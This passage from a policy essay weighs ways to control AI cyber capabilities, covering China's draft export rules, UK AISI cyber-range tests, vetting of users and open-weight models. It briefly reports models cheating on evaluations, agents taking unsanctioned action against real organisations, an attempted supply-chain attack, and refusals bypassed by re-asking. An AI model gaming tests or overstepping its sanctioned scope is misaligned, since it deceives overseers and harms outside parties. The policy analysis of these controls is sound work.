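The draft's exemptions matter more than the technologies it lists. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), is well over the size threshold but would be exempt because its developer published the weights in July. A company that later open-sources a listed AI technology would get a licence automatically, usually as soon as it files. Companies could also sell foreigners access to a restricted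 model through an API (a connection between programs), an app or a website without a licence, but installing the model on a foreign customer's own machines would count as an export.

So the Norwegian maintainer could use the largest Chinese models over the internet, the kind of use that the US order in June treated as an export. The draft seems designed mainly to stop Chinese companies' know-how from passing into foreign ownership, and less to keep cyber skills away from foreigners. To deal with ageing thresholds, the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. It has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, but AI will need much more frequent changes.

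### What the AI Security Institute measured

A control could be based on tests of what a model can do rather than on stand-ins such as size and compute. AISI runs such tests on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planted 32-step route through them, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

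AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It has stronger defences and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

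This is strong evidence that cyber capability can be measured. Twelve successes in twelve runs would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were under about 78%, and the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is very clear. The results are weaker evidence about real companies because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching the network.

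A legal threshold would also have to specify a budget for each test run. If AISI had stopped each run at $100, GPT-6.2 Astra would have failed at least half of them, because half cost $168 or more. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable a model appears and even how fast the field seems to be moving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run (the chunks of text that models read and write), AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A criminal gang can easily afford $429, so a threshold based on cheap runs would be far too lenient on the developer.

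The choice of test can matter even more than the budget. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on hard than on medium, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building exploits. A rule that set its threshold using ExploitBench would therefore cover GPT-6 Astra, but one that used Irregular's elite challenges would not.

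Testers can also overrate a model. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, meaning that models sometimes reached the goal without showing the skill being tested. An inspector therefore has to check what the model did as well as its score.

The hardest choice for a regulator is whether to test with safeguards on or off. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, so its results describe the underlying model, not the public service. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then get the same score, so Anthropic would gain nothing under the rule from making Fable safer. With safeguards on, the score depends on how hard the testers try to get past them. In February, AISI published an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. A regulator could use the score with safeguards off to decide whether a model needs strict safeguards, and the score with them on to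 decide whether they are good enough.

Compliance would be fairly easy to check while the model stays the same. The developer could publish a hash of the weights it submitted for testing, much as Anthropic publishes hashes of its findings, and an inspector could compare it with the hash of the weights on the company's servers. Any further training changes the hash, so the rule would have to say which updates need a new test. The inspector would also need a secure laboratory, because in one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack.

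Even an accurate capability test doesn't separate attack from repair, because both use the skills it measures, such as finding the missing length check and writing a file that proves it's missing. If the rule required a licence for every foreign user of a high-scoring model, the Norwegian maintainer would lose access to the models best able to help her. A government can use the test to identify which models to worry about, but it needs another rule to decide who may use them.

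### Vetted users

The June order was a crude control on users because it sorted them by nationality alone, which is a very weak indicator of whether someone intends to repair software or attack it. The order barred the Norwegian maintainer from using Fable but would have allowed an American criminal to use it.

Vetting users one by one makes more sense, and AI companies already do it. Anthropic chose its Project Glasswing partners, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts. But access can depend on more than trustworthiness. In April Anthropic wanted to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 120. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed this because it was concerned about misuse and thought Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. The opposition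 can't have lasted long, since Glasswing had about 200 partners by June.

The developer of a hosted model can log every request and cut off a customer within seconds. An inspector could compare the customer list with the identity records and read a sample of the logs. Those logs would contain details of unpatched flaws, so the inspector would need to protect them as carefully as the developer does.

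An identity check shows who opened an account, but not who is using it today. Suppose 200 organisations each give 25 people access, and one account in 5,000 is stolen, lent or sold each month. On average, one account a month would then pass to an unauthorised user, and the chance of at least one doing so in a given month would be about 63%. With 50 organisations, that chance would be about 22%. The developer can look for signs such as a bank's account suddenly being used to examine a rival's software, but a thief who copies the customer's normal habits would be hard to spot. A limit on each account's daily use would make a stolen one less useful.

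Vetting also tends to leave out volunteers such as the Norwegian maintainer, who lack the security department, lawyer and contract with the AI company that a large bank has. Madhavapeddy ran into this problem with his own library in August. Strict checks on organisations are therefore likely to favour defenders who already have the most help.

Checking a maintainer's claim could be fairly easy. The AI company could send her a random code and ask her to publish it in her project's official repository, which only someone with control of the project can do. It could then give her a stronger model for work on that project only. An attacker might pass this check by copying another project's code into his own repository, but the company could compare what he submits with well-known public software. Some attackers would still get through by rewriting the code first. The company could instead scan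 the maintainer's code itself and send her the results, as Anthropic does with its scanning service. That keeps impostors from using the model, but it also means she can't ask the model questions or use it to test her repair.

### End use and sellers of intrusion services

An end-use rule restricts what someone does with a tool, rather than the tool itself. The US licence exception for hacking tools already works partly this way, because it depends on whether the system's owner has consented.

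A government can enforce an end-use rule only if someone can find out what the end use is. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, for example, exporters need a licence when they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, "large" means more than 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but they are plenty for running a finished model. The rule adds together sites that work as one system and still applies if a data centre takes on such a customer later. Data centres must check who owns their customers. An inspector can therefore work from chip counts, contracts and company registers.

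An AI company can't see end use nearly as well. The Norwegian maintainer and a criminal could equally well ask it to "find the flaws in this library and show that they are real", because anyone can download open-source code. The difference comes afterwards, when the maintainer writes a patch and the criminal attacks somebody. If the law held the AI company responsible for whatever it had "reason to know", the company's safest response would be to refuse both requests.

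Companies that sell break-ins are in a better position to know how their customers use what they buy. A government could require a licence to sell foreign clients access to computers without the owners' consent, or to sell the tools and support for gaining such access. The rule would not cover a penetration tester hired by a bank, because the bank has agreed to the test in writing. Researchers who report flaws to a maintainer or accept rewards from the software's maker would also be exempt. The rule would cover a spyware vendor, which works so closely with its customers that it could hardly claim not to know what they were doing.

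Inspectors could ask for the client's signed permission for each job and compare it with invoices and server records. This should work well for established companies, which have auditors and bank accounts. A seller with forged permissions might deceive an inspector for a while, but the inspector can usually check with the supposed client.

Exploit brokers, who buy unpublished exploits and resell them to governments, are a hard case because a researcher who sells to a broker does the same technical work as one who reports to a vendor. But it is fair to regulate the sale, because everyone involved expects the buyer to use the exploit on people who haven't agreed to it. So it seems possible to regulate those who sell exploits for attack without affecting researchers who report or publish flaws.

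The rule would still depend on governments refusing licences, which they have often granted to spyware companies. AI may also shrink the market the rule covers. If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, a security service with a few engineers has less reason to hire a foreign company, and if it doesn't hire one, there is no sale to license.

### Open-weight models and developers abroad

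All five definitions work poorly for a model that anyone can download. The developer can't log its use, withdraw it or check who has it. Safeguards that depend on monitoring requests are lost when people run the model themselves, and training a model to refuse is often easy to undo. AISI testers had little need to undo this training in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which refused a few tasks and usually complied when they asked again.

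AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the network ranges, it was closer to Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. AISI doesn't predict how soon open models will match the leap Mythos Preview made in April.

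Kimi K3's results in July were mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it well below the newest closed models. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It also never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. But TechInformed reports that it reached the end of The Last Ones, a range with a planted route and no defenders, in one attempt, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. That one success doesn't make the two models equal, but it suggests that the lag may be shorter for stringing known techniques together than for building new exploits.

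Comparing models at the same token limit probably overstates how far open models lag for an attacker on a budget. A 100-million-token attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If each of those attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. But a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, so the real figure could be much lower.

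The country whose developers publish these models could act before release. China's draft would do little to restrict such releases, because it gives open-source releases automatic licences. American export law can affect a Chinese company that trains a model in China only through the company's supply of American chips. The November rule may slow such a company down, but it does not control what the company publishes.

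Developers could also try to leave dangerous skills out of a model. In October AISI reported that removing certain biological data before training worked for open models of proteins, though further training might restore the ability. This method looks less promising for cyber skills, because a model that has learned nothing about how memory flaws work also can't repair the compression library.

### What a few months' delay is worth

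A control on closed models can at best keep an ability from most attackers until open models catch up, which takes four to seven months by AISI's figures. The control's value depends on how many flaws people repair in that time.

At the recent pace of about 3.2 known patches a day, maintainers would fix about 390 of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog in four months and 680 in seven, or 9% to 15% of the total, even if no new reports arrived. If they are releasing twice as many patches as Anthropic knows about, the range is 17% to 31%. The delay helps much more with software from companies like those on Project Zero's list, which fix nearly all reported flaws within 90 days, but it does almost nothing for the owner of a hospital scanner that nobody will update.

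The delay also helps only if defenders can use the better model while attackers can't. American Glasswing partners went without Mythos 5 for 14 days in June, which is 7% to 11% of such a lead. The Norwegian maintainer, who was never a partner, would have had none of that lead.
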